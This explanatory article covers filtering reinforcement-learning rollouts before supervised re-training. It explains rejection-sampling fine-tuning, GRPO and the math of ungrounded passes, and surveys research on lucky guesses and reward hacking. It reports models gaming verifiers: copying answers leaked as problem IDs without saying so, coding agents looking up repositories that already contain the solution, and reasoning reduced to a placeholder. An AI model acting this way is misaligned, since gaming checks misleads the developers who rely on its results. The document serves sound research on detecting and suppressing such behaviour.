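# Filtering reinforcement-learning rollouts to remove lucky guesses and reward hacks before supervised re-training

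## How successful rollouts become training data

Rollout filtering is a step in training language models and the AI agents built on them. Developers let a model attempt many tasks, select the attempts that succeeded, and then train a model to reproduce them. But an attempt can succeed for a bad reason. For example, the model may guess the right option on a multiple-choice question or exploit a bug in the program that grades its code. If the filter checks only the result, it keeps such an attempt, and a model is then trained to reproduce it.

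Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible next output given everything so far. In a language model, each output is a token, meaning a word or a piece of one. A rollout, or trajectory, is one complete attempt by the policy at a task, including its reasoning, tool calls and final answer. The verifier is a program or judge model that marks a rollout's result as correct or incorrect. It can compare the final number with a reference answer for school mathematics, or run the submitted code against tests for programming. A false positive is a wrong result that the verifier marks as correct.

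### The pipeline

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1, describes a well-known pipeline of this kind. At each training step in the first stage of reinforcement learning, the policy generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions. For reasoning tasks, simple rules then scored the answers by comparing math results with a reference answer and running code against test cases. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models (models trained to predict a score) for these tasks because it had found them susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training.

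DeepSeek updated the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. If the $G$ rollouts in a group earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, rollout $i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, within limits on how far the policy may move. For example, if 4 of the 16 answers in a group are right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

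After this stage, DeepSeek used the trained policy to generate several answers to each of a larger set of prompts and kept only the correct ones. Where no rule could check an answer, an older model, DeepSeek-V3, compared it with the reference answer. The engineers also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, and they added about 200,000 for other tasks such as writing and translation. They then ran supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example outputs token by token, followed by a second stage of reinforcement learning.

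Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the middle part of this sequence, means sampling many rollouts, discarding those that fail a filter, and running SFT on the rest. Lambert traces the name to computational statistics in *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of a textbook on post-training. Statisticians who cannot draw from a complicated distribution draw from a simpler one and reject the samples that fail a test. Lambert describes the method as one of the most widely used and least documented in its field, and says it has no canonical implementation.

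Papers use the abbreviation "RFT" for different methods. *Agent Q* (2024) uses it for "reinforced fine-tuning", meaning SFT on filtered rollouts. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses it for "reinforcement fine-tuning", meaning reinforcement learning as opposed to SFT.

An outcome filter keeps a rollout if its final result passes the verifier. A process filter also checks how the rollout reached that result, sometimes with a process reward model, which is trained to score the individual steps of a solution. *LongVT* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied a process filter to questions about long videos. It kept a rollout only if the answer was right and the time span the model picked overlapped the annotated one with an intersection over union (IoU, shared length divided by total length covered) of at least 0.3.

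Process filters are meant to catch ungrounded successes, which are rollouts that pass the outcome filter through a guess, a leak or an exploit instead of the intended work. A lucky guess reaches the right answer by chance, without reasoning that supports it, while a reward hack exploits a flaw in the task or the verifier. Two measures describe a filter's performance: purity, the share of kept rollouts that are grounded, and yield, the share of all rollouts that the filter keeps.

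### What the model imitates

Call the set of kept rollouts $\mathcal{D}^{+}$, each a pair of a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, and write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to $y$. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning maximises the sum of log-probabilities over the kept set, as Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, write it:

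$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}^{+}}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}^{+}}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The second form splits the output into its tokens $y_t$. Every token of a kept rollout has the same weight, so training reinforces a false step in the reasoning as strongly as the step that settled the answer.

Reinforcement learning starts from a different quantity, the expected reward $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]$. Its gradient, the policy gradient, is

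$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

Now let the reward be 0 or 1, and estimate the expectation from $N$ rollouts of the current policy. Failures have $r=0$ and drop out, which leaves

$$\nabla J(\theta)\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}^{+}}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta).$$

So training on the filtered rollouts is equivalent to a policy gradient without the negative examples. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) made this argument in *STaR* for their own method, described below. The match is exact only for the first step, because the policy then changes while the data stay fixed, and SFT usually takes many steps on the same data.

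A related argument covers those later steps. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that produced the data. The expected reward of the new policy equals the average of $r\cdot\pi_\theta/\pi_0$ over rollouts from $\pi_0$, provided $\pi_0$ can produce everything $\pi_\theta$ can. Since $u\ge 1+\log u$ for any positive $u$,

$$J(\theta)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\Big[\,r(x,y)\Big(1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\Big)\Big],$$

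and the only part of the right-hand side that depends on $\theta$ is the filtered SFT objective. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) contains the proof, which follows earlier work by Qin and Springenberg. SFT on successes therefore raises a floor under the expected reward. The floor drops further below the true value as the new policy departs from the one that made the data, a weakness noted in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025).

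Dropping the failures has a practical attraction. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so the objective has a ceiling and training on it is stable, whereas training that pushes failures down has no such limit and can wreck a model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) sets out this trade. The price is that nothing pushes back against a bad habit that sometimes works. Return to the group of 16 with 4 right answers, and suppose that all 16 open with the same empty sentence and then pick an option at random. Under GRPO the advantages sum to zero, so the shared opening gets no net push in either direction. Under rejection-sampling fine-tuning the four winners go into the corpus, and the model learns the opening from each of them. Xiong's team also found that training on successes alone quickly lowers the policy's entropy, the spread of its choices, and so limits exploration. In their runs GRPO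 started more slowly and ended ahead, and it also came out ahead in the controlled comparison by Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*

In a hypothetical set of four-option questions, a policy guesses in 80% of its rollouts and works the problem out in the other 20%. Guesses are right 25% of the time and worked solutions 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 rollouts, a filter that checks only the final answer keeps 200 guesses and 180 worked solutions, for a yield of 38% and a purity of 47%. A model that matched the kept set perfectly would guess 53% of the time, and a second round would reduce that to about 24%. Repeated filtering removes lucky guesses because they fail more often than worked solutions, but it increases the share of any reward hack that never fails. If 5% of rollouts use such a hack and honest attempts succeed half the time, the odds of the hack double with every round, and after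 three rounds it makes up about 30% of the data.

### Why re-train after reinforcement learning

One reason to add a round of imitation after reinforcement learning, even though the policy already has the skill, is cost. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a vision-language model for robots, calls reinforcement learning an expensive way to scale reasoning. Its developers used their trained policy to write four candidate solutions for each question in a large pool that had answers but no reasoning. Each candidate had to pass the reward used in reinforcement learning and satisfy a critic model that checked for incoherent or shortcut reasoning. The developers also favoured questions on which the surviving candidates agreed, to guard against lucky guesses. About a million examples remained. Agreement screens out scattered guesses, but a shortcut that leads to the same answer every time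 will still pass.

The same developers had a second motive. They write that rollouts from the reinforcement-learning run "entangle correct and spurious reasoning", and the policy at the end of the run covers a narrow range of behaviour, which further fine-tuning would have preserved. They went back to the checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's parameters) from before any fine-tuning and trained it on the new corpus together with ordinary question-and-answer data. *CUA-Master* (2026) takes a similar approach with a computer-using agent. To avoid drift, each round of SFT starts from the same base checkpoint and uses a growing set of verified rollouts.

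Re-training from a fresh checkpoint is also a convenient way to merge several policies into one model. *MintAct* (2026), which presents an agent that operates phones, computers and websites, used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist in each domain. The specialists then produced rollouts, a judge model removed the unsuccessful ones, and a single model was trained on the rest: roughly 37,800 rollouts for mobile, 21,000 for desktop, 7,000 for the web and 24,000 for visual tools. For the same problem in recommendation systems, *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) tried both rejection-sampling fine-tuning and an alternative in which the single model writes its own rollouts and the specialists correct them.

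Yang and colleagues trained their video model with SFT, then GRPO, then SFT again on 15,353 of the model's own filtered rollouts from early reinforcement-learning runs. They credit the last SFT stage with stabilising what the model had learned about using its video tool.

The measured benefits are modest. *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), on a model for images and video, reports an average of 60.37 on mathematical benchmarks after reinforcement learning alone, and 62.24 after a round of rejection sampling and a repeat of the reinforcement learning. *DR Tulu* (2025), on a model for long research questions, reports a counter-example. Fine-tuning an SFT model on its own filtered rollouts before any reinforcement learning improved it, but reinforcement learning produced a better model when it started from the original SFT model, so the developers left the extra step out of the final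 run. One possible reason is the loss of entropy that Xiong's team measured, because a model that has just imitated its own successes may explore less.

### Whose rollouts

The kept rollouts can come from a different model than the one being trained. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes the common arrangement in which a separate teacher model writes the solutions. In the paper's baseline, a mathematics model wrote 16 solutions per problem, a verifier kept the correct ones, and two other models were trained on them. The derivation above does not cover this case because the data do not come from the student's own distribution. The student also picks up the teacher's flaws.

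Training on data from another source also tends to make a model forget more of what it already knew. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning and SFT at equal performance on a new task. Models forgot more the further their output distribution on that task had moved from the original model's, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Reinforcement learning favours solutions close to the original model, while SFT can end up arbitrarily far from it. Experiments in *Retaining by Doing* (2025) suggest that this difference comes mainly from training on the policy's own data, rather than from other features of the algorithm. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* adds a theoretical case, in a simple one-token model, where SFT causes forgetting even though every demonstration is correct, because the model also has to fit the demonstrator's style.

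The distinction between a model's own rollouts and borrowed ones is not always sharp. In the robot model's pipeline, a checkpoint went through a long stretch of reinforcement learning, and the resulting policy generated the rollouts used to re-train the original checkpoint. Those rollouts therefore partly differed from what the checkpoint would have produced itself.

The clear advantage of rollouts from other models is variety. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reports results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning brought the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to 35.9% accuracy. Adding the model's own filtered solutions raised that to 41.7%, and pooling solutions from several models raised it to 49.3%. The 7-billion-parameter model got about 53 of 100 samples per question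 right on average, but only about five of those used different calculations.

### From STaR to DeepSeek-R1

Zelikman and colleagues built the first loop of this kind for language models in 2022, inspired partly by an older reinforcement-learning method called expert iteration. Their Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning for every question in a training set. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions, STaR reached 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times larger.

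Zelikman's team stated that their method assumes reasoning that leads to a correct answer is better than reasoning that does not. They acknowledged that bad reasoning gets through when chance alone produces many right answers, as with yes-or-no questions, and called filtering it out an open problem. STaR made this problem worse by also training the model on reasoning it had worked out backwards from a known answer. For questions the model got wrong, the researchers showed it the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led there, and then deleted the hint from the training example. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried this technique in preliminary experiments for *Beyond Human Data* and got many more solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning. Their own method does not use it.

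*RAFT* (2023) introduced a variant that ranks samples with a reward model and keeps the best. Its developers pointed out that people can inspect the filtered data before training and notice whether the policy has begun to exploit the reward. In the same year, Yuan and colleagues gave rejection-sampling fine-tuning its name in work on mathematics. They discarded solutions with wrong answers, then ran the equations in the remaining solutions in Python and discarded any with calculation errors. This was an early but narrow process filter, since a solution's arithmetic can be correct even when its reasoning is wrong.

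Gulcehre and colleagues proposed ReST, which alternates between generating samples and training on those above a rising reward threshold. Singh and colleagues simplified it to ReST-EM, which scores samples as right or wrong and restarts from the base model in every round. Compared with continuing from the previous round's model, restarting gave similar results on the target task and transferred much better to other tasks. More than a couple of rounds brought little further gain. DeepSeek-R1 then used the same procedure between two large stages of reinforcement learning, and the 2025 and 2026 pipelines described above follow that pattern.

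Researchers in semantic parsing, the task of translating a sentence into a small program, had met this problem years earlier. They often knew the correct output for a sentence but not the correct program, so they rewarded any program that produced that output. A program that produces it for the wrong reason is called spurious. *Neural Symbolic Machines* (2016) gives the example of a program that answers a question about where someone died by looking up their place of birth, which is correct whenever the two places are the same.

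In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) found that at least 1,600 programs per example, on average, produced the right output in their data, but almost none of them captured the meaning of the sentences. In one example, the instruction was to move the man in the yellow hat. A program that moved the person in the red shirt also earned the reward, because in that picture they were the same man, but a model trained on it would learn that "yellow hat" means a red shirt. Guu's team also showed that training does not correct such errors on its own, because these spurious programs tend to be shorter, so a policy finds them first, and rewarding them makes them even more probable. If a spurious program starts out 100 times as probable as the correct one, it receives about 99% of the gradient, although both earn the same reward.

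Researchers in semantic parsing developed remedies similar to process filters for rollouts. In *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017), programs had to judge whether a sentence was true of an image. A program earned its reward only if it was right about four different images, which cut the chance of success by luck from 1/2 to 1/16. In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, Lee, Kim and Jung (2023) ran all candidate programs, compared their execution results and removed the outliers by majority vote. Such a vote helps only if most of the surviving programs are not wrong in the same way.

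## Why a correct answer does not show that the task was solved

Passing the verifier is good evidence that the policy solved the task only if other ways of passing are rare. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that let a policy pass without solving the task: flaws in the verifier, hints in the prompt that leak the answer, and answer spaces so small that a guess often succeeds. The paper calls all such passes reward hacking, including lucky guesses.

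### Verifier flaws, leaked hints and small answer spaces

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) give an example of a flawed verifier. The task was to find both $a$ and $1/b$, where $a$ is the integer part of √2 and $b$ is the decimal part. The reference answer in the dataset was √2 + 1, which covers only $1/b$. The verifier compared only final answers, so it passed solutions that ended in 2.414, the rounded value of $1/b$. One of these solutions had calculated $1/b$ as 2.42, then broke down into strings of unrelated words, and still ended with 2.414.

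To study leaked hints, Wang's team took mathematics problems from the Big-Math dataset and hid the correct answer in each prompt, disguised as a problem ID. On one problem, the model wrote a plausible solution that arrived at the hinted answer, 6, and never mentioned the ID. Without the hint, it answered 5. Leaks also occur outside such experiments, as when coding agents looked up later versions of a code repository that already contained the solution.

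AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice questions in analytical logic, has a small answer space. A policy can collect rewards on it by always choosing the option that is most often correct in the training data. This can happen even when the questions and grading contain no errors, because the multiple-choice format lets wrong reasoning end in a right answer.

Sometimes the exploit is visible in the written reasoning, where a reader can catch it. Wang's team studied implicit cases, where the reasoning looks legitimate, and built a detector, described below, that uses the model's gradients. In their runs on Big-Math and AR-LSAT, accuracy rose steeply on the training questions but stagnated or fluctuated on the test questions. Developers who saw only the training rewards would have concluded that the model was learning the task.

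### The share of passes that are ungrounded

Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a rollout truly solves the task, and $\varepsilon$ the chance that an unsolved attempt passes anyway. Assume that the verifier never rejects a rollout that solved the task. Then a share $\alpha$ of all rollouts pass because they solved it, and a share $(1-\alpha)\varepsilon$ pass without having solved it. Dividing the second share by the total gives the ungrounded share of the passes:

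$$\Psi=\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}.$$

The purity of an outcome filter is $1-\Psi$, and its yield is the denominator in the formula for $\Psi$, which Rao and colleagues derive from Bayes' theorem. They call the ungrounded passes false positives, although many have the right final answer.

The table shows the calculation for four-option questions, where a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and for open-answer questions, where one in a hundred unsolved attempts passes.

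| Question type | $\varepsilon$ | $\alpha$ | Rollouts that pass | Passes that are ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 0.25 | 0.8 | 85% | 6% |
| Four options | 0.25 | 0.1 | 32.5% | 69% |
| Open answer | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10.9% | 8% |
| Open answer | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1.1% | 91% |

An open answer format helps a great deal at a given difficulty, but it does not make a pass trustworthy on a question the policy almost never solves. Half of the passes are ungrounded when $\alpha=\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is 20% for the four-option questions and about 1% for the open ones.

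An average over a dataset can hide a high ungrounded share among passes on hard questions. If a dataset has equal numbers of four-option questions with $\alpha=0.8$ and with $\alpha=0.1$, and developers sample one rollout for each, about 23% of all passes are ungrounded, and more than four-fifths of those come from the hard half. If the developers then drop the easy half to focus training on what the model cannot yet do, the ungrounded share of the corpus rises to 69%.

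In the extreme case, the answer is leaked and the policy can always copy it. Then $\varepsilon$ is 1 and every rollout passes, so the verifier's verdict carries no information and the ungrounded share is $1-\alpha$.

Rao's team acknowledge that the formula simplifies by treating $\varepsilon$ as a constant. They compare this to assuming that a student guesses uniformly at random on every question beyond their knowledge. Real students and models guess better than this. A policy that can rule out two of four options guesses right half the time, which at $\alpha=0.1$ raises the ungrounded share from 69% to 82%.

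### Successes that took many attempts

The formula does not depend on $N$, the number of attempts at a question, so for any one question the sixteenth rollout is no more suspect than the first. But the number of attempts affects which questions enter the data. If a question's first pass comes only at the sixteenth attempt, $\alpha$ is probably low for that question, and low $\alpha$ means a high ungrounded share.

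Rao's team first make this precise with a point estimate. One pass in $N$ attempts suggests a pass rate of $1/N$. Setting $\alpha+(1-\alpha)\varepsilon$ equal to $1/N$ and solving for $\alpha$ gives

$$\hat\alpha=\max\Big(0,\;\frac{1/N-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\Big),$$

and putting this back into the formula gives an ungrounded share of $\varepsilon(N-1)/(1-\varepsilon)$ for as long as $N$ is below $1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, that is 5% for a question that needed two attempts, 16% for four, 37% for eight and 79% for sixteen. From twenty attempts on, the estimate of $\alpha$ is zero, and luck alone explains the pass.

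A single pass is weak evidence of the pass rate, so they also give a version that starts from a uniform prior over $\alpha$ and averages over the remaining uncertainty. Each additional failure before the first pass multiplies the likelihood by the probability of failing, which is lowest when $\alpha$ is high. This shifts the posterior toward lower values of $\alpha$, so the expected ungrounded share rises strictly with $N$.

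They then tested the prediction. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, wrote up to eight responses to each mathematics problem, and an answer-matching verifier marked them. The researchers sorted the problems by how many attempts it took to get at least one pass and one failure. From each group they drew 100 responses that had passed, and three people with doctorates in mathematics checked them without knowing which group each response came from. Two judge models checked samples of 1,000 per group.

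| Who checked | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

Each percentage is the share of passing responses that the checker rejected. With 100 responses per group, the increase from 28% to 35% could be due to chance, but the increase from 28% to 49% is too large for that. Only one person checked each response, so the study does not measure how much experts would disagree. The 28% also overstates the average for a whole corpus, because the study excludes problems on which the first two responses both passed.

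The results support the direction of the theory's prediction better than its size, because the rise is more gradual than the point estimate implies. A constant $\varepsilon$ of about 0.22 would reproduce the 28% at two attempts but predict between 56% and 84% at three to four attempts, where the mathematicians found 35%.

The better of the two judge models flagged about half as many responses as the mathematicians did, and the other flagged about a quarter as many. This gap matters because most large measurements of flawed reasoning rely on similar judge models.

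In a second experiment, Rao's team deliberately replaced 20% of the reference answers with "0" and measured how often Llama-3.1-8B produced a solution that ended in the planted answer. The rate was 4.3% with two attempts per question and 28.1% with sixteen. Sampling more attempts therefore makes it more likely that a solution will match the answer key even when the key is wrong.

Fewer attempts do not necessarily make a better model. The researchers trained on pairs of a preferred and a rejected rollout, a method called Direct Preference Optimization. With clean labels, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 21.7% on five benchmarks with two attempts per question and 20.7% with sixteen, while Qwen3-4B averaged 56.7% with two and 57.8% with sixteen. With the planted errors, Llama's accuracy was 12.7% with two attempts and 19.1% with sixteen, because two attempts produced about a quarter as many training pairs.

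A short solution may be another warning sign. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) cut rollouts from two 30-billion-parameter models after 90% of their reasoning and had the models finish them again. If the reasoning had settled the answer, the new ending should agree with the old one. Continuations of correct rollouts sometimes ended in a wrong answer, and shorter correct rollouts were less certain. Many continuations of incorrect rollouts ended in a right answer, so an outcome filter also discards good reasoning. The test needs no judge model, but it measures only how settled the answer was, so a shortcut that the model follows with full confidence would pass.

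### Whether reinforcement learning removes lucky guesses

Reinforcement learning might remove lucky guesses by itself, since they fail more often than sound solutions. Rollouts collected late in training would then need no process filter. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) formalized this idea as a theorem about GRPO in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*.

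Let $p$ be the share of rollouts whose reasoning is correct, meaning accurate and complete. Let $a$ be the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and $b$ the chance that incorrect reasoning does. In a large group the mean reward is $pa+(1-p)b$. Subtracting it from $a$ and from $b$, and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards, gives the average advantages:

$$\text{correct reasoning: }\frac{(1-p)(a-b)}{\sigma},\qquad \text{incorrect reasoning: }\frac{-p\,(a-b)}{\sigma}.$$

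Wen's team assume that $a$ is greater than $b$, which they call logical coherence. Under this assumption, correct reasoning has a positive average advantage and incorrect reasoning has a negative one, so the update makes correct reasoning more likely even though the reward depends only on the answer.

A lucky guess receives the same advantage as correct reasoning. On four-option questions with $p=0.1$, $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, that advantage is +1.44. Incorrect reasoning averages −0.16 only because each wrong guess receives −0.69. So the theorem does not imply that the kept data become purer. Suppose that training doubles the pass rate from 30% to 60% and raises every kind of passing rollout in the same proportion. If 30% of the passes were flawed before, 30% are still flawed afterwards, even though correct reasoning has grown, as the theorem predicts, from 21% to 42% of all rollouts.

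Sound reasoning does not always reach the correct answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Wen's team concede that a bias from earlier training may lead a model to right answers through wrong reasoning, which GRPO would then reinforce. A leaked answer has the same effect, because copying it succeeds more often than solving the problem. In Wang's Big-Math runs, more than 90% of the rollouts relied on the planted hint after about 20 training steps.

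#### Measuring the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen's team were responding to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), which compared trained models with their base models by Pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts is right. Reinforcement learning raised the score for a single attempt, but the base models overtook the trained ones when given enough attempts. This suggested that training had only made it easier to sample solutions the base models could already produce.

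Luck inflates Pass@K when $K$ is large. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that picked one at random each time would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts on 64% of the questions. Wen's team therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning. If $C$ of $G$ sampled responses have the right answer, and $D$ of them have both the right answer and correct reasoning, the two measures are

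$$\text{Pass@}K=1-\frac{\binom{G-C}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}},\qquad \text{CoT-Pass@}K=1-\frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}.$$

A judge model with 8 billion parameters checked each piece of reasoning three times. The researchers reported results for reasoning that passed at least one check, most checks or all three. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning on about 17,000 mathematics problems.

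The base model caught up on Pass@K, as before, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, up to 1,024 attempts. The two measures differ because some of the base model's correct answers were lucky. In one problem, a rhombus has its corners on a hyperbola and its diagonals cross at the origin. The base model assumed that the rhombus was a square and placed the crossing point on the curve instead of at the origin, yet still arrived at the correct answer, 480.

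The advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model could already solve most problems within a few attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen's team attributed this to the training data, which contained only math problems with whole-number answers.

The judge may be unreliable, given how much Rao's judges missed. At large $K$, a single wrongly approved solution is enough to count as a success, and the base model has more chances to get one because it produces more right answers with flawed reasoning. This error would tend to narrow the gap between the base and trained models. The gap could also be overstated if the trained model writes more polished mistakes that the judge fails to catch. Wen's team inspected difficult cases by hand, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

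The conference version, by Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), adds programming results that can be assessed without judging the reasoning. On most versions of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning stayed ahead of the model it started from in Pass@K. They argue that running code makes guessing much harder, although weak tests also let wrong programs through. They also fine-tuned models on reasoning from different stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning from after the reinforcement learning could reproduce the trained model's performance on new questions. This is encouraging for anyone who re-trains on rollouts, but it does not mean the rollouts are free of flaws.

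Wen's team repeated the training of DAPO-Qwen-32B and tracked how many of the responses with a right answer also had correct reasoning. That share rose from the first steps and kept rising, but slowly. After 180 steps the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, yet a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. The theorem helps explain this, because the push toward correct reasoning is proportional to $a-b$, which is close to zero on a question where flawed reasoning nearly always reaches the right answer.

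#### Reasoning that the answer does not depend on

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures: whether the model uses its reasoning at all, and whether a reader could reach the answer from that reasoning.

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) comes from cutting the reasoning short. The researchers keep only its first $k$ tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ of the answer it originally gave. With $T$ tokens in the full reasoning,

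$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}\big(p_k,\,p_T\big),$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, here applied to whether the model gives that answer or not. A CIR near zero means that the model had settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning.

To measure Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), the researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to another model, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if that model reaches the same answer both times and 0 if not. The measure is lenient, since reasoning can score 1 with steps missing.

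Yu's team trained Qwen2.5-3B by GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and algorithmic exercises. Training raised accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1. At the end of one run on futoshiki, a logic puzzle, the model's entire reasoning was "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt.

The researchers then trained a second set of models to answer directly, with no reasoning. The comparison showed that the original policy had dropped its reasoning mainly on tasks where reasoning did not improve accuracy. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, final accuracy was on average about 5 percentage points higher for the models that answered directly. Reasoning improved accuracy by about 18 points on tasks where either measure had ended high.

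CIR and SR both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On eight tasks with scores near zero, Yu's team fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by a stronger model before applying the same reinforcement learning. With 64 of these examples, CIR ended at about 0.4 and SR at about 0.65. Without them, SR fell below 0.1.

#### Where the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement between Wen's and Yu's teams comes from measuring different things. Wen's judge checks whether the steps are valid, while CIR measures whether the answer depends on them. A model can write a valid derivation of an answer it had already chosen. Wen's team also studied a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, on competition mathematics, while Yu's team studied models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on puzzles.

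When Yu's team ran the same training on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, CIR and SR rose along with accuracy. Accuracy went from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

The two papers do disagree about how far this result extends. Wen's team state their theorem for any prompt, assuming that correct reasoning succeeds more often (at rate $a$) than incorrect reasoning (at rate $b$). On many of Yu's tasks, the model does equally well with empty or vague reasoning, so $a$ and $b$ are nearly equal and the reward gives it no incentive to reason properly. This is consistent with the theorem but contradicts the general claim in the title of Wen's paper. An outcome reward favours sound reasoning on tasks that the model cannot pass without it.

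*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more directly conflicting result in mathematics itself. The team also measured how many right answers rest on flawed reasoning, with a 32-billion-parameter model as the judge. In three models, 20% to 40% of the correct rollouts contained an invalid step. The share was highest on questions the model rarely got right, as the formula for $\Psi$ predicts. The team then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on the same problem set that Wen's team used. Accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share stayed at about 30%.

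Wen's team saw that share fall in a larger model with a different judge, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Many flawed successes still remained in both runs, so rollouts collected late in training still need to be checked.

Ding and colleagues also tried treating flawed successes as failures. The model improved more slowly at first, but then did markedly better on AIME 2024 than under the ordinary reward. They concluded that flawed successes help a weak model to get started and hold back a stronger one. Their final method gives a sound success a reward of 1, a flawed success 0 and a failure −1. Because GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the group average, this method encourages flawed successes while failures outnumber sound successes, and discourages them once sound successes outnumber failures. Models trained this way had fewer flawed successes and higher accuracy,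 and the extra checking added less than 20% to the training time.

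## Requiring overlap with the right moment in a video

A process filter suits video questions well because a model can often guess the answer without watching. The evidence usually appears at a known time, so a program can check whether the model looked there. Yang and colleagues measured the guessing by giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, only the text of each question. On VideoMME, a benchmark of four-option questions about videos, it got 40.1% right without the video and 64.3% with it, compared with about 25% for random choice. They suspect that the model had memorised some of the benchmark. On VideoSIAH-Eval, their own benchmark, which offers no answer options, it scored 12.7 without the video and 33.8 with it.

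### The three training stages of LongVT

LongVT, which Yang and colleagues built on this model, has a tool for cropping videos. The model first sees frames sampled sparsely from the whole video. It can then give the tool a start and end time in seconds, and the tool returns more closely spaced frames from that stretch. The model then either answers or crops again, for up to five turns.

Training begins with SFT on about 248,000 examples, including 19,161 demonstrations of tool use written by larger models. The team calls this stage a cold start and found it necessary. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, it almost stopped calling the tool and its performance collapsed.

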